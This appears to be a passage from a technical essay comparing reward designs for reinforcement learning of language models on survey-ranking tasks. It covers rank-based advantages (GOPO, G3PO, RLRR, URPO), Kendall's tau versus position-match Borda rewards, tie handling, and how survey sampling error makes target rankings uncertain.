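The change matters most when scores are close together. Suppose four replies score 0.90, 0.89, 0.20 and 0.10. GRPO gives them advantages of about 1.01, 0.98, −0.86 and −1.13, so the top two get nearly the same advantage. GOPO gives them 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so the 0.01 gap between the first and second replies counts as much as the 0.69 gap between the second and third.

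That would be a poor choice if the scores were precise, but Choi and colleagues argue that they usually aren't, because reward models learn from comparisons between replies. Such a model can be good at picking the better of two replies even if its scores don't reliably show how much better that reply is.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and eight replies per prompt. To compare the trained models, GPT-5 read a reply from each and picked a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. The reply that won a majority of the criteria won the comparison. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

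For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO's win rate against GRPO ranged from 52% to 61% on summaries and from 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the training step and sampling temperature. The published figures average about 57% on summaries and 53% on chat. The lead did not always last. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the win rates on summaries were between 46% and 54% at the last two checkpoints.

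The gain in speed was clearer. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. On summaries with the largest model, it did so at step 100, and GPT-5 preferred that checkpoint to the final GRPO model 52% of the time.

Some of this speed may come from larger updates rather than from using ranks. Choi and colleagues calculate that the mean square of GOPO's advantages is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)). With eight replies this is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, so a typical advantage is about 31% larger. They link the larger updates to faster convergence and faster movement away from the reference model. Training with GOPO's advantages divided by 1.31 would show how much of the gain remains when the updates are the same size.

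With many more replies per prompt, GRPO's most extreme advantages become larger than GOPO's. GOPO's advantages stay between −2 and 2, whereas the largest possible GRPO advantage grows with the number of replies. It is already 2.65 when one of eight replies is correct.

### A reward model that ranks a list

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that equal-sized comparison. Its method, RLRR, can give a reply with rank r the reward (r_max − r)/(r_max − 1), where r_max is the worst rank. This is a Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO's standard rescaling then restores the usual spread of advantages, so using ranks doesn't automatically make the updates larger.

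On a writing benchmark, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on one reward model's scores reached 72.88 points, and training on the ranks of those scores raised this to 73.64. With a second reward model, the score rose from 73.12 to 74.71. Both gains are modest but in the same direction as GOPO's.

Changing how the ranking is made brought a larger improvement. Niu and colleagues trained a ranking reward model that ranks four replies together instead of scoring each separately. With it, the writing model reached 81.33. But this change also replaced the judge and its training data, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of comparing replies side by side.

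Ranks can also provide a training signal when a right-or-wrong reward gives every solution to a prompt the same score. In the GRPO runs of Niu and colleagues, the share of prompts with both correct and incorrect solutions fell below 40% late in training. A ranking still distinguishes between eight correct solutions, but it gives some of them negative advantages, which would discourage correct answers. RLRR therefore limits the penalty on a correct solution to 0.001.

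### When correctness is checkable

The program can check survey rankings against a target, which it can't do with summaries. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) tested GOPO on another checkable task, judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results. A 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 54.7% with GOPO and 57.7% with GRPO. This doesn't show that using ranks is worse, because GRPO was rewarded for correct answers, while GOPO received scores from a model that judges reasoning steps.

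Their own method, G3PO, ranks every correct reply above every incorrect one and uses the reasoning score only to order replies within each set. It then assigns evenly spaced advantages, as GOPO does. G3PO reached 59.5%. In one illustration with six replies, the reply with the best reasoning score is wrong. GOPO would give it the maximum advantage of 2, while G3PO gives it −0.4.

Pronesti and colleagues also change how ties are handled, which matters for short outputs. GOPO's formula gives each reply a different rank. If a model wrote the same survey ranking eight times, the copies would have equal rewards but get advantages from 2 to −2, because the ties would be broken arbitrarily. G3PO gives tied replies the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, so all eight copies would get an advantage of 0.

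With ties handled this way, ranking the outputs under an exact-match reward only changes the scale of the advantages. If one of eight rankings is correct, it gets an advantage of 2 and each of the others gets −0.29. GRPO gives 2.65 and −0.38, which have the same seven-to-one ratio.

Basing advantages on the outputs' ranks changes the effect of the position-match Borda reward but doesn't correct the order in which that reward places them. When the six rankings of three answers each appear once, the reversal C,B,A has the third-highest reward and B,A,C the fourth. With evenly spaced advantages, they receive 0.4 and −0.4. The reversal had an advantage of 0 under GRPO, so in this case switching to ranks would make training encourage the reversal.

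## Kendall's rank correlation as a reward

The position-match reward can score a complete reversal above a small mistake because it compares positions. With a Kendall reward, the program instead checks whether the model put each pair of answers in the same order as the target, wherever they are in the list. The reward is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Maurice Kendall proposed this measure, now known as Kendall's tau (τ), in *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938).

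### Counting the pairs

K answers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If D of those pairs are in the wrong order, then

τ = 1 − 4D/(K(K − 1)),

which is the form that Valz and McLeod use in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*. Four answers form six pairs, so in the running example τ is 1 − D/3.

Suppose the model writes B,C,A,D, the ranking that the prompt gives as a format example. The target is A,B,C,D.

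| Pair | First in the target | First in B,C,A,D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | wrong |
| A and C | A | C | wrong |
| A and D | A | A | right |
| B and C | B | B | right |
| B and D | B | B | right |
| C and D | C | C | right |

Four pairs are in the right order and two are in the wrong order, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The exact-match reward for this ranking is 0, and the position-match Borda reward is 0.1 because only D is in the correct position.

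*The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient* (Abdi, 2007) explains τ as the probability that a randomly chosen pair is in the right order minus the probability that it is in the wrong order. Here those probabilities are 67% and 33%. D is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that would turn the model's ranking into the target. In this example, moving A left past C and then past B takes two swaps.

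Srewa and colleagues define the Kendall reward with the same "rank" notation that makes their Borda formula ambiguous, so a program could compare the wrong lists. To compute τ correctly with SciPy, a Python library that many researchers use for this, a program must pass it the rank of each answer. Suppose the target is C,A,B and a program instead passes the letters in the order listed, numbered A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. The complete reversal B,A,C would then score 0.33 instead of −1, while A,C,B, with only one pair wrong, would score −1 instead of 0.33. A test with a target in alphabetical order wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both methods then give the same value.

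### What random rankings earn

Abdi lists τ for all 24 orderings of four items. The table groups these orderings by the number of wrong pairs and adds a last column with the advantages GRPO would assign if it sampled each ordering once.

| Wrong pairs | τ | Number of orderings | Example | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | A,B,C,D | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 | A,B,D,C | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 5 | B,C,A,D | 0.68 |
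| 3 | 0 | 6 | D,A,B,C | 0 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 5 | C,D,A,B | −0.68 |
| 5 | −0.67 | 3 | D,C,A,B | −1.36 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | D,C,B,A | −2.04 |

Valz and McLeod's derivation explains this pattern by counting, for each answer in the model's ranking, the earlier answers that should have come after it. The count is always 0 for the first answer, 0 or 1 for the second, 0 to 2 for the third and 0 to 3 for the fourth. In B,C,A,D the counts are 0, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to the two wrong pairs. There are 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible sets of counts, and each belongs to exactly one ranking. In a random ranking, the counts are therefore independent, and each is equally likely to take any of its possible values.

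The average counts are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so a random ranking has three wrong pairs on average and a mean τ of 0. Adding the variances of the counts and converting to the scale of τ gives a variance of

2(2K + 5)/(9K(K − 1)),

the formula that also appears in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*. For four answers this is 0.24, a standard deviation of 0.49.

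For random rankings, Kendall's rank correlation averages 0 for any number of answers, whereas the position-match reward averages 1/K for K answers. But the correlation's standard deviation falls as lists get longer, from 1 for two answers to 0.35 for six. GRPO removes this difference by rescaling rewards within each prompt. PPO with whitening across a batch doesn't, so two-answer questions would tend to produce larger updates than six-answer ones.

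With Kendall's correlation, a random guess scores 0 on average, but a valid ranking can score as low as −1. If a program gives 0 to a reply that repeats or omits a letter, as would be natural with the other two rewards, that reply scores higher than nine of the 24 valid rankings. *FinRankGRPO* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a related reward, based on Spearman's correlation, that gives the lowest possible score, −1, to any ranking with missing, duplicated or invented items.

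The variance also helps in judging reported results. Deng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rank 15 investment funds by their returns over the following week. Its average τ over 314 test weeks was 0.015, close to the best result in their main comparison, 0.016. For random rankings of 15 items, τ has a standard deviation of 0.19, so its average over 314 independent weeks has a standard deviation of about 0.011. Random rankings would average 0.015 or more about 8% of the time, so the model's result is weak evidence of any ability to rank the funds.

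### Credit for each corrected pair

Correcting any one pair raises τ by 4/(K(K − 1)), or 0.33 with four answers. A ranking that differs from the target always has at least one pair of neighboring answers in the wrong order. Swapping those two answers raises the reward, because it corrects their order and leaves every other pair unchanged.

The position-match Borda reward doesn't have this property. It gives A,D,C,B a reward of 0.6 because A and C are in their correct positions. Swapping D with C, or C with B, corrects a pair but lowers the reward to 0.4. Swapping A with D instead lowers it to 0.2. Under Kendall's measure, A,D,C,B gets 0, and either correction raises this to 0.33.

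Kendall's measure also suits the way a language model writes a ranking, one letter at a time. Writing a letter settles its order relative to every letter still to come. Suppose PPO predicts the reward after the first letter, and the model would choose the remaining letters at random. The expected rewards are:

| First letter | Exact match | Position-match Borda | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
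| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| C | 0 | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| D | 0 | 0.17 | −0.50 |

The Kendall reward puts the four openings in the target's own order. Exact match treats the three wrong openings alike, and the position-match reward puts them in reverse order. This is because starting with D leaves the second and third places, which carry more weight than the fourth, still available for the correct answers. (These figures are exact calculations for random completions, and a trained model's completions would differ.)

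Random guessing also rarely produces equal rewards, since eight random rankings of four answers would all earn the same τ on only about 0.002% of prompts. But a trained model may write the same wrong ranking eight times, and any reward based only on the ranking would then be the same for all eight outputs.

*Ranking-aware Reinforcement Learning for Ordinal Ranking* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by sometimes replacing low-reward outputs with correct or high-reward answers. Its models order images by a person's age, the number of objects or aesthetic quality. The replacement made little difference. On sets of four face photographs, it raised the average τ from 0.825 to 0.831.

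Hao and colleagues' experiments give better evidence that a model can learn from τ. The ranking reward included (τ + 1)/2, the share of pairs in the right order, along with terms for the length of the list and its consistency with the model's own numerical estimates. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on this reward raised its average τ on sets of four images from 0.704 to 0.823 for age and from 0.677 to 0.842 for aesthetic quality. A model trained only to estimate the age or quality of each image reached 0.802 for age and 0.814 for quality. The experiments didn't include exact match or a position-based reward, so they don't show whether τ was the best choice.

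### The same cost at the top and the bottom

The main limitation of τ for survey rankings is that it penalizes a swap at the top of the list as much as one at the bottom. B,A,C,D and A,B,D,C each have one wrong pair and earn 0.67, but the first gets the country's most common answer wrong, while the second only puts "no opinion" above "about right" in the last two places. The first mistake is worse for someone who mainly wants to know what most people think. The position-match reward distinguishes the two rankings, giving 0.3 to the first and 0.7 to the second.

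Equal treatment is sometimes desirable. Deng and colleagues chose Spearman's correlation partly because it penalizes errors evenly across the list, which they consider important for building a portfolio. That argument would also apply to τ, but it is less persuasive for a survey question whose last two answers are both rare. Weighted versions of τ can give more importance to the top of the list.

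Spearman's correlation penalizes large displacements more than τ does. If the target ranking is A,B,C,D, then B,A,D,C swaps two pairs of neighbors, while B,C,A,D moves A two places down. Both rankings have two wrong pairs, so both have a τ of 0.33. Spearman's correlation squares the displacements, so it is 0.6 for the first ranking and 0.4 for the second. A designer who considers one badly misplaced answer worse than two slight errors would prefer Spearman's correlation.

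Hauke and Kossowski (2011) write in *Comparison of Values of Pearson's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients* that Kendall's and Spearman's correlations usually lead to the same conclusion in practice. They say Spearman's is more popular mainly because it is easier to compute, an advantage that no longer matters. The choice matters more when a program averages rewards from several groups, because the ranking with the highest average τ is the one that the Kemeny rule, a voting method, selects.

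### Tied scores

A model that writes a list of distinct letters can't produce a tie, but one that writes a score for each answer can. In the companion task of Srewa and colleagues, the model writes four shares rounded to two decimal places, so two shares can be equal. They also used the Kendall reward in some training runs on that task.

Kendall's original measure, now known as tau-a, counts a tied pair as neither right nor wrong but still includes it in the total number of pairs. Another version, tau-b, adjusts the denominator:

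τ-b = (C − D)/√((C + D + T)(C + D + U)),

where C is the number of pairs in the right order, D the number in the wrong order, T the number tied only in the model's scores and U the number tied only in the target. Without ties, the two versions are identical.

If the model gives A and B a share of 0.40 each, C 0.15 and D 0.05, one pair is tied and the other five are in the correct order. Tau-a is then 5/6, or 0.83, while tau-b is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91.

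The difference affects what the model is rewarded for doing when it is unsure. If it broke the tie by guessing, it would score 1 for a correct guess and 0.67 for a wrong one. With even odds, the average is 0.83, the same as tau-a gives for the tie. Under tau-b, the tie scores higher on average than guessing unless the guess has more than about a 74% chance of being right. Training with tau-b could therefore teach a model to give equal scores to answers it finds hard to separate. None of the cited studies tests this, but it could easily happen by accident, since SciPy uses tau-b by default and has no option for tau-a.

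The incentive matters less when τ is used only to evaluate a model after training. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), for example, reports tau-b as one of several measures of how well a model ranks five replies.

If the model gives every answer the same score, tau-a is 0, but tau-b is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. A training program needs a separate rule for that case.

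*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule to train a model that ranks translations. The reward is the share of pairs whose predicted relationship matches the true one, and a tie counts as correct only if the two translations are equally good. In the example above, tying A and B would lower the reward as much as reversing them. Discouraging false ties is useful because the scores later serve as GRPO rewards for training a translation model, which would learn nothing from equal rewards.

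Reinforcement learning raised a ranking model's average accuracy on outside tests from 62.3% to 64.4%. Part of that gain may come from a second reward added to make the scores more consistent.

### URPO: one model as writer and judge

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes τ part of a complete training method. The method uses GRPO to train one model both to write replies and to judge them, without a separate reward model.

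To train the model to judge replies, the program shows it a question and N replies whose order of preference is known. The model writes a score for each reply, and its reward is Kendall's tau-a between the order of its scores and the known order. GRPO samples eight sets of scores for each prompt.

The model then writes eight replies to an open-ended instruction, receives all eight in a single prompt and scores each one. Those scores become the rewards for the replies. Training also includes mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program can check. For the first 100 steps, Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended instructions so that the model can learn to score replies before its scores affect its writing.

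Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so a model learning to judge gets the same reward for scores of 9, 8 and 1 as for 9, 2 and 1. But the spacing matters when the scores become rewards for the model's own replies. GRPO would encourage the middle reply in the first case, with an advantage of 0.56, and discourage it in the second, with an advantage of −0.56. Converting the scores to ranks, as GOPO does, would remove this dependence on spacing, which the tau reward never trained the model to get right.

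The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. RewardBench tests how well a model identifies the better of two replies. AlpacaEval tests how well it follows open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | RewardBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.22 | 41.61 |
| Separate generative reward model | 83.55 | 42.24 |
| URPO with all three kinds of data | not reported | 44.84 |
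| URPO without open-ended instructions | 85.15 | 31.43 |
| URPO without preference data | 62.39 | not reported |

In the second row, the RewardBench score belongs to the reward model and the AlpacaEval score to the model trained with it. URPO's two best-known results, 85.15 on RewardBench and 44.84 on AlpacaEval, also come from different training runs. The model that judged replies best was much worse at following instructions because its training data included no open-ended instructions.

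The method also beat a separate generative reward model on AlpacaEval with two other base models, by 41.49 to 36.15 for a version of Llama 3.1 and by 39.25 to 36.77 for Qwen3-8B. These comparisons support combining the writer and the judge, but they don't isolate the effect of τ. Lu and colleagues attribute the RewardBench gain over the separate reward model to the reasoning problems, which that model didn't train on. Without examples of human preferences, the model scored only 62.39, which shows that it needed them to become a good judge. But removing those examples also removed the τ reward, so we can't tell from this result whether another way of scoring the same examples would have worked as well.

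No experiment in *URPO* replaces τ with another reward. The choice of reward would make little difference for much preference data, because each example has only one preferred reply and one rejected reply. With two replies, τ is 1 if the model scores the preferred one higher, −1 if it scores the rejected one higher and 0 if the scores are equal. Apart from ties, this is a right-or-wrong signal. τ can give partial credit for an incorrect order only when an example has at least three replies.

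## How each reward treats partly correct rankings and uncertain targets

Four answers, as in the Germany question, can be ordered in 24 ways, enough to show how differently the three rewards treat a partly correct ranking. The table gives the most revealing cases for the target A,B,C,D. Neither ranking study publishes such a comparison. The table's figures, and any below without a named source, are exact calculations from the reward formulas.

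| Model's ranking | What is wrong | Exact match | Position-match Borda | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A,B,D,C | last two swapped | 0 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| A,C,B,D | middle two swapped | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B,A,C,D | top two swapped | 0 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| D,B,C,A | first and last exchanged | 0 | 0.5 | −0.67 |
| B,A,D,C | top two swapped, last two swapped | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B,C,D,A | A moved from first to last | 0 | 0 | 0 |
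| D,C,B,A | complete reversal | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The fourth row is the oddest. D,B,C,A puts the least popular answer first and the most popular last, yet it earns a higher Borda reward than B,A,C,D, which only swaps the top two. D,B,C,A gets the two middle places right, which carry half of the total weight, while B,A,C,D gets the two bottom places right, which carry 30%. Kendall's measure rates B,A,C,D as much closer to the target, because it has only one of its six pairs in the wrong order, while D,B,C,A has five.

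If GRPO sampled each of the 24 orderings once, D,B,C,A would get an advantage of 0.94 with the Borda reward and −1.36 with the Kendall reward. B,A,D,C would get −0.94 with Borda and 0.68 with Kendall. The two rewards would therefore push the model in opposite directions on both rankings.

Nine of the 24 orderings put no answer in its correct place and earn no Borda reward. They include B,A,D,C, which has four pairs in the right order, and the complete reversal, which has none. Like exact match, the Borda reward does not distinguish among these nine.

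Over all 24 orderings, the correlation between the Borda and Kendall rewards is about 0.53. Both rewards give the two orderings different scores in 201 of the 276 possible pairs. In 57 of those 201 pairs (28%), the ordering with the higher Borda score has the lower Kendall score. Borda's correlation with exact match is 0.59, slightly higher than its correlation with Kendall, while Kendall's correlation with exact match is 0.42.

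These figures weight a complete reversal as heavily as a near miss, which is unrealistic for a model whose rankings are already partly correct. If we keep only the orderings with at most two wrong pairs, the correlation between the Borda and Kendall rewards rises to 0.84. The choice between them should therefore matter most for a weak model, or early in training.

### Is the Borda reward more stable?

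Srewa and colleagues chose the Borda reward for *APPA* as more informative than exact match and, on short lists, more stable than Kendall's measure.

The Borda and Kendall rewards often distinguish between wrong rankings that exact match scores the same. Two different orderings picked at random get the same reward 92% of the time under exact match, compared with 16% under Borda and 15% under Kendall. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* attributes its gains to such distinctions among wrong answers, although averaging its graded reward with a right-or-wrong one generally worked better than using either alone.

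The second half of the claim is wrong if "stable" has its natural meaning, that a small change in the ranking causes only a small change in the reward. Swapping the top two answers in a perfect ranking lowers the Borda reward by 70% of its range. The same swap lowers Kendall's τ from 1 to 0.67, a sixth of its range.

The result holds for any two neighbors, not just the top two. Swapping neighbors in a perfect ranking of K answers lowers the Borda reward by at least 6/(K(K + 1)) of its range, and always lowers the Kendall reward by 2/(K(K − 1)) of its range. The Borda loss is larger for every list of more than two answers. With four answers, it is at least 30%, compared with 17% for Kendall.

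A perfect ranking is the least favorable starting point for the Borda reward, because every answer is in its correct place and can only move away from it. A fairer test averages over all 24 orderings and all three swaps of neighbors. On average, a swap then changes the Borda reward by 25% of its range and the Kendall reward by 17%, so the Kendall reward is still steadier.

Over random rankings of four answers, the Borda reward and Kendall's τ vary by about the same amount relative to their ranges. The standard deviation is 0.27 for the Borda reward and 0.49 for τ, but τ's range is twice as long. Both vary more on shorter lists. The Borda reward's standard deviation is 0.35 for three answers and 0.5 for two.

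The Borda reward is never negative, and some calculations in the ranking studies require non-negative rewards. For example, their fairness index is 1/(1 + CoV²), where CoV is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. Suppose a ranking earns a Kendall's τ of 0.67 in one country and −0.33 in another. The mean is 0.17 and the index is 0.10. Hao and colleagues converted each τ to (τ + 1)/2 in their image-ranking experiments. That conversion would change the rewards here to 0.83 and 0.33 and raise the index to 0.84, even though the model's ranking is the same.

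*APPA* leaves a question out of the fairness index if its mean reward is below one millionth, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. With the raw τ, that rule would also drop every question with a negative mean reward, and those are the questions on which the model's rankings were worst. The Borda reward avoids these problems, and so does Kendall's after the conversion, which takes one line of code.

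Srewa and colleagues may instead have meant that training runs more smoothly with the Borda reward. *APPA* includes no Kendall runs for comparison, and its tables give one figure per setting, without the spread across repeated runs.

### Near-ties in survey results

So far we have assumed that the target ranking is certain. But a survey reaches only a sample of the population, so when two answers have similar shares, the sample may put them in the wrong order.

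Suppose that in the running example 41% of the whole population really thinks Germany has too much influence (A) and 39% thinks it has too little (B). Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the formula for the uncertainty of such a gap. With n respondents chosen by simple random sampling, the standard error is

√((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n),

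where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. For 1,000 respondents this comes to 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the two-point gap itself. If pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 24% of the surveys would put B ahead of A. (If 41% and 39% were only the results of one survey, a second survey of the same size would reverse them about 31% of the time, because both surveys contain error.)

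Pollsters usually publish the margin of error for a single share, which makes the gap between two shares look more certain than it is. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that the margin for the difference between two candidates is about twice as large. This is because when one share is too high by chance, the other is probably too low.

Real surveys are also less precise than simple random samples of the same size. Interviewers often visit people in clusters, and pollsters weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. Clustering and weighting increase the variance by a factor called the design effect. Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) lists design effects of 1.33 for Germany, 1.78 for the United Kingdom and 2.18 for Italy, each with about 1,000 respondents. With Italy's design effect, the chance of reversing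 a 41–39 split rises from 24% to about 32%. India's survey reached 3,545 people but had a design effect of 3.20, so it was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,100.

Rankings are even less certain for demographic groups within a country. In Pew's example of a subgroup of about 160 people, the margin of error on a difference is 16 points. A survey of a group that small would reverse the 41–39 split about 39% of the time, which is not much better than chance. In the ranking studies, the network that predicts the shares adds its own error.

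Close results are common in practice. Pew Research Center's *Topline Questionnaire* (2017) gives the shares in ten European countries for the actual question about Germany's influence. Three of the countries are shown here.

| Country | Too much | Too little | About right | DK/Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 46% | 3% | 42% | 10% |
| Hungary | 49% | 8% | 36% | 7% |
| Spain | 68% | 4% | 24% | 4% |

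The top two answers were close only in the United Kingdom. In five of the ten countries (Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain), two lower-ranked answers were within two points of each other, and in Greece and Spain they were equal after rounding. In four of the five, one of these answers was "DK/Refused".

The size of the gap between two answers doesn't fully determine how reliable their order is, because small shares vary less from sample to sample. In Italy, 10% said "too little" and 8% gave no answer. A simple random sample of 1,000 people would reverse that order about 7% of the time, compared with 24% for a two-point gap between 41% and 39%.

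### What a doubtful pair does to each reward

Suppose the survey gives the true order A,B,C,D as the target 76% of the time and B,A,C,D the other 24%. The table shows the average reward for a model that always writes one of these rankings.

| | Exact match | Position-match Borda | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward for A,B,C,D | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Average reward for B,A,C,D | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
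| Difference | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation over random rankings | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

All three rewards still favor the true order as long as the survey gets the pair right more than half the time. On questions like those in the first row, a model that knew the population's true order would average only 0.76 under exact match, which limits what a test can show.

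Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives their size after whitening. By that measure, the order of A and B counts more than seven times as much under exact match as under Kendall's, and about four times as much under the Borda reward. These ratios assume random outputs, so they would change during training.

A strong signal about A and B isn't necessarily a fault, and it is easier to judge against the signal about C and D, a pair that the survey has settled. C leads D by 15% to 5%, and a sample of 1,000 would practically never reverse them. If the model writes A,B,D,C instead of A,B,C,D, its average reward falls by 0.76 under exact match, 0.30 under Borda and 0.33 under Kendall. So the Kendall reward puts about half as much weight on the doubtful pair as on the settled one, while the Borda reward puts more weight on the doubtful pair (0.36) than on the settled one (0.30).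 Someone who cares mostly about the top answer might accept Borda's weighting, but it makes the reward most sensitive to errors in the target where the contest for first place is close.

These averages describe many questions or many repeated surveys, but the pollsters ran the survey only once for each question. If that survey happened to put B first and the program used the result throughout training, the model would lose reward every time it wrote the true order, and further training would not correct the mistake. The loss would be the full 1 point under exact match, 0.7 under the Borda reward and 0.33 under Kendall's.

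In the ranking studies, the target rankings may change during training. In *APPA*, each country's predictor scores the model's outputs using a small, newly drawn sample of that country's known answers as context. Different samples can produce slightly different shares, so two nearly tied answers could switch order from one batch to the next, and the same ranking would then earn a different reward. These errors could average out during training, unlike an error in the original survey, but until then they would add noise to the updates.

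### Treating near-ties as ties

One remedy is to stop asking the model to order answers that the survey can't separate, which requires a rule for identifying them. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) gives one for rankings based on people's first choices, the kind of data that opinion surveys provide. The method compares every pair of answers by the share of people who chose each, and keeps the probability of even one false claim below a chosen level. An answer's best possible rank is one more than the number of answers shown to be ahead of it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of answers minus the number shown to be behind it.

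In the running example with 1,000 respondents, the tests would separate every pair except A and B. A and B could each rank first or second, while C would be third and D fourth.

If the target order of A and B is uncertain, a Kendall reward can skip that pair and score the other five, so A,B,C,D and B,A,C,D both earn 1. The organizers of a yearly competition for machine translation metrics at one time did something similar, using only pairs of translations with clearly different human ratings. With exact match or the Borda reward, the program could compare the output with both acceptable targets and keep the higher score.

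The main drawback is lost information. A survey that puts A two points ahead is still fairly good evidence that A leads, but the model would learn nothing from it. With small samples, this could remove most of the ranking. Bazylik and colleagues applied their method to party support in Australia, and the seven least populous territories had too few respondents to learn anything useful about the ranks. The method also assumes independent interviews, so clustering and weighting would need a separate adjustment.

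Ties of this kind don't always sort the options into separate groups. Suppose 36% choose A, 33% choose B, 30% choose C and 1% choose D. With 1,000 respondents, ordinary tests at the 5% level can't separate A from B or B from C, but they do separate A from C. A pairwise reward can skip the first two pairs and still score the third. Exact match and the Borda reward need complete rankings as targets, so the program would have to list every ordering consistent with the tests.

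Letting the model write ties itself would require a different reward as well as a different prompt. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, point out that none of the existing versions of τ directly rewards a correctly predicted tie. In their example, people gave four of six translations the same rating. One metric reproduced those ties and got one pair out of 15 wrong. Another gave all six translations different scores and got the six tied pairs wrong. The two metrics have almost the same tau-b, 0.78 and 0.77, but the proportion of pairs they judged correctly, including ties, is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

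*A New Correlation Coefficient for Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (2018) notes that the statisticians Emond and Mason proposed a replacement for tau-b because it is undefined when a ranking ties every item. Leaving such cases out of the average can inflate it. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one translation metric's scores into a few wide bands, the metric tied all the translations of some difficult sentences. Those sentences dropped out, and the metric's average correlation rose sharply. A language model that could write ties might likewise learn to tie every item on difficult survey questions.

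### Weighting pairs by margin

A second remedy keeps every pair but weights each one by the gap between its two shares. The reward is the total gap of the pairs in the right order minus the total gap of the pairs in the wrong order, divided by the total for all pairs. In the running example, the gaps are 2 points for A and B, 26 for A and C, 36 for A and D, 24 for B and C, 34 for B and D, and 10 for C and D, which add up to 132. The ranking B,A,C,D puts only A and B in the wrong order, so its reward is (130 − 2)/132, or about 0.97.

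Unlike the three original rewards, this one distinguishes a close contest from a landslide. The next table compares the running example with a country where the shares are 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%.

| Model's ranking | Ordinary Kendall | Weighted, shares 41, 39, 15, 5 | Weighted, shares 90, 5, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B,A,C,D | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| A,C,B,D | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| A,B,D,C | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
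| A,D,C,B | 0 | −0.03 | 0.95 |

Putting B first is a trivial error in the first country and a serious one in the second. The reward requires no cutoff and is defined unless all the shares are equal.

The calculation is closely related to the Borda count. With four answers, the program can multiply the first-place answer's share by 3, the second's by 1, the third's by −1 and the fourth's by −3, then add the results. For A,B,C,D this gives 123 + 39 − 15 − 15 = 132, the same total as before. The multipliers are evenly spaced, like Borda points, so weighting Kendall's pairs by their margins is equivalent to giving each answer Borda points for its place and multiplying them by its share.

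This form also shows why the reward copes well with sampling error. The total changes in proportion to the shares and doesn't jump when two answers change places. For any given ranking, errors in the shares would cancel out on average if pollsters repeated the survey. (Dividing by the total for all pairs disturbs this slightly, because that total comes from the same shares. GRPO could skip the division, since it rescales the rewards for each prompt.)

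The disadvantage is clearest in the last column, where one answer dominates. The model gets nearly full reward for putting that answer first and little more for ordering the rest correctly. The ranking A,D,C,B reverses the last three answers and still earns 0.95. This is a problem for a user who wants the whole ranking, especially since a survey of 1,000 people is enough to show that an answer with 5% support is ahead of one with 2%.

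A designer concerned only about sampling error could instead weight each pair by its reliability. One natural weight is 1 minus twice the chance of a reversal, which is 0 when both orders are equally likely and 1 when the order is certain. In the running example, the pair A and B would have a weight of 0.52 and the other pairs almost exactly 1. B,A,C,D would then earn 0.81, between the 0.67 of the ordinary Kendall reward and the 0.97 of the margin-weighted one. But this method needs the sample size and design effect of every survey, and predicted shares have neither.

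Both kinds of weighting would fit the setup of the ranking studies, because each country already computes its rewards from its own predicted shares and would not have to send the server more data. Neither study tried them.

### Training on the shares

The third remedy is to have the model predict the shares instead of a ranking, as in the companion task of Srewa and colleagues. The reward then depends on how close the predicted shares are to the target. If the target is 0.41, 0.39, 0.15 and 0.05 and the model swaps the first two numbers, the reward barely falls. A reward based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, would still be above 0.999.

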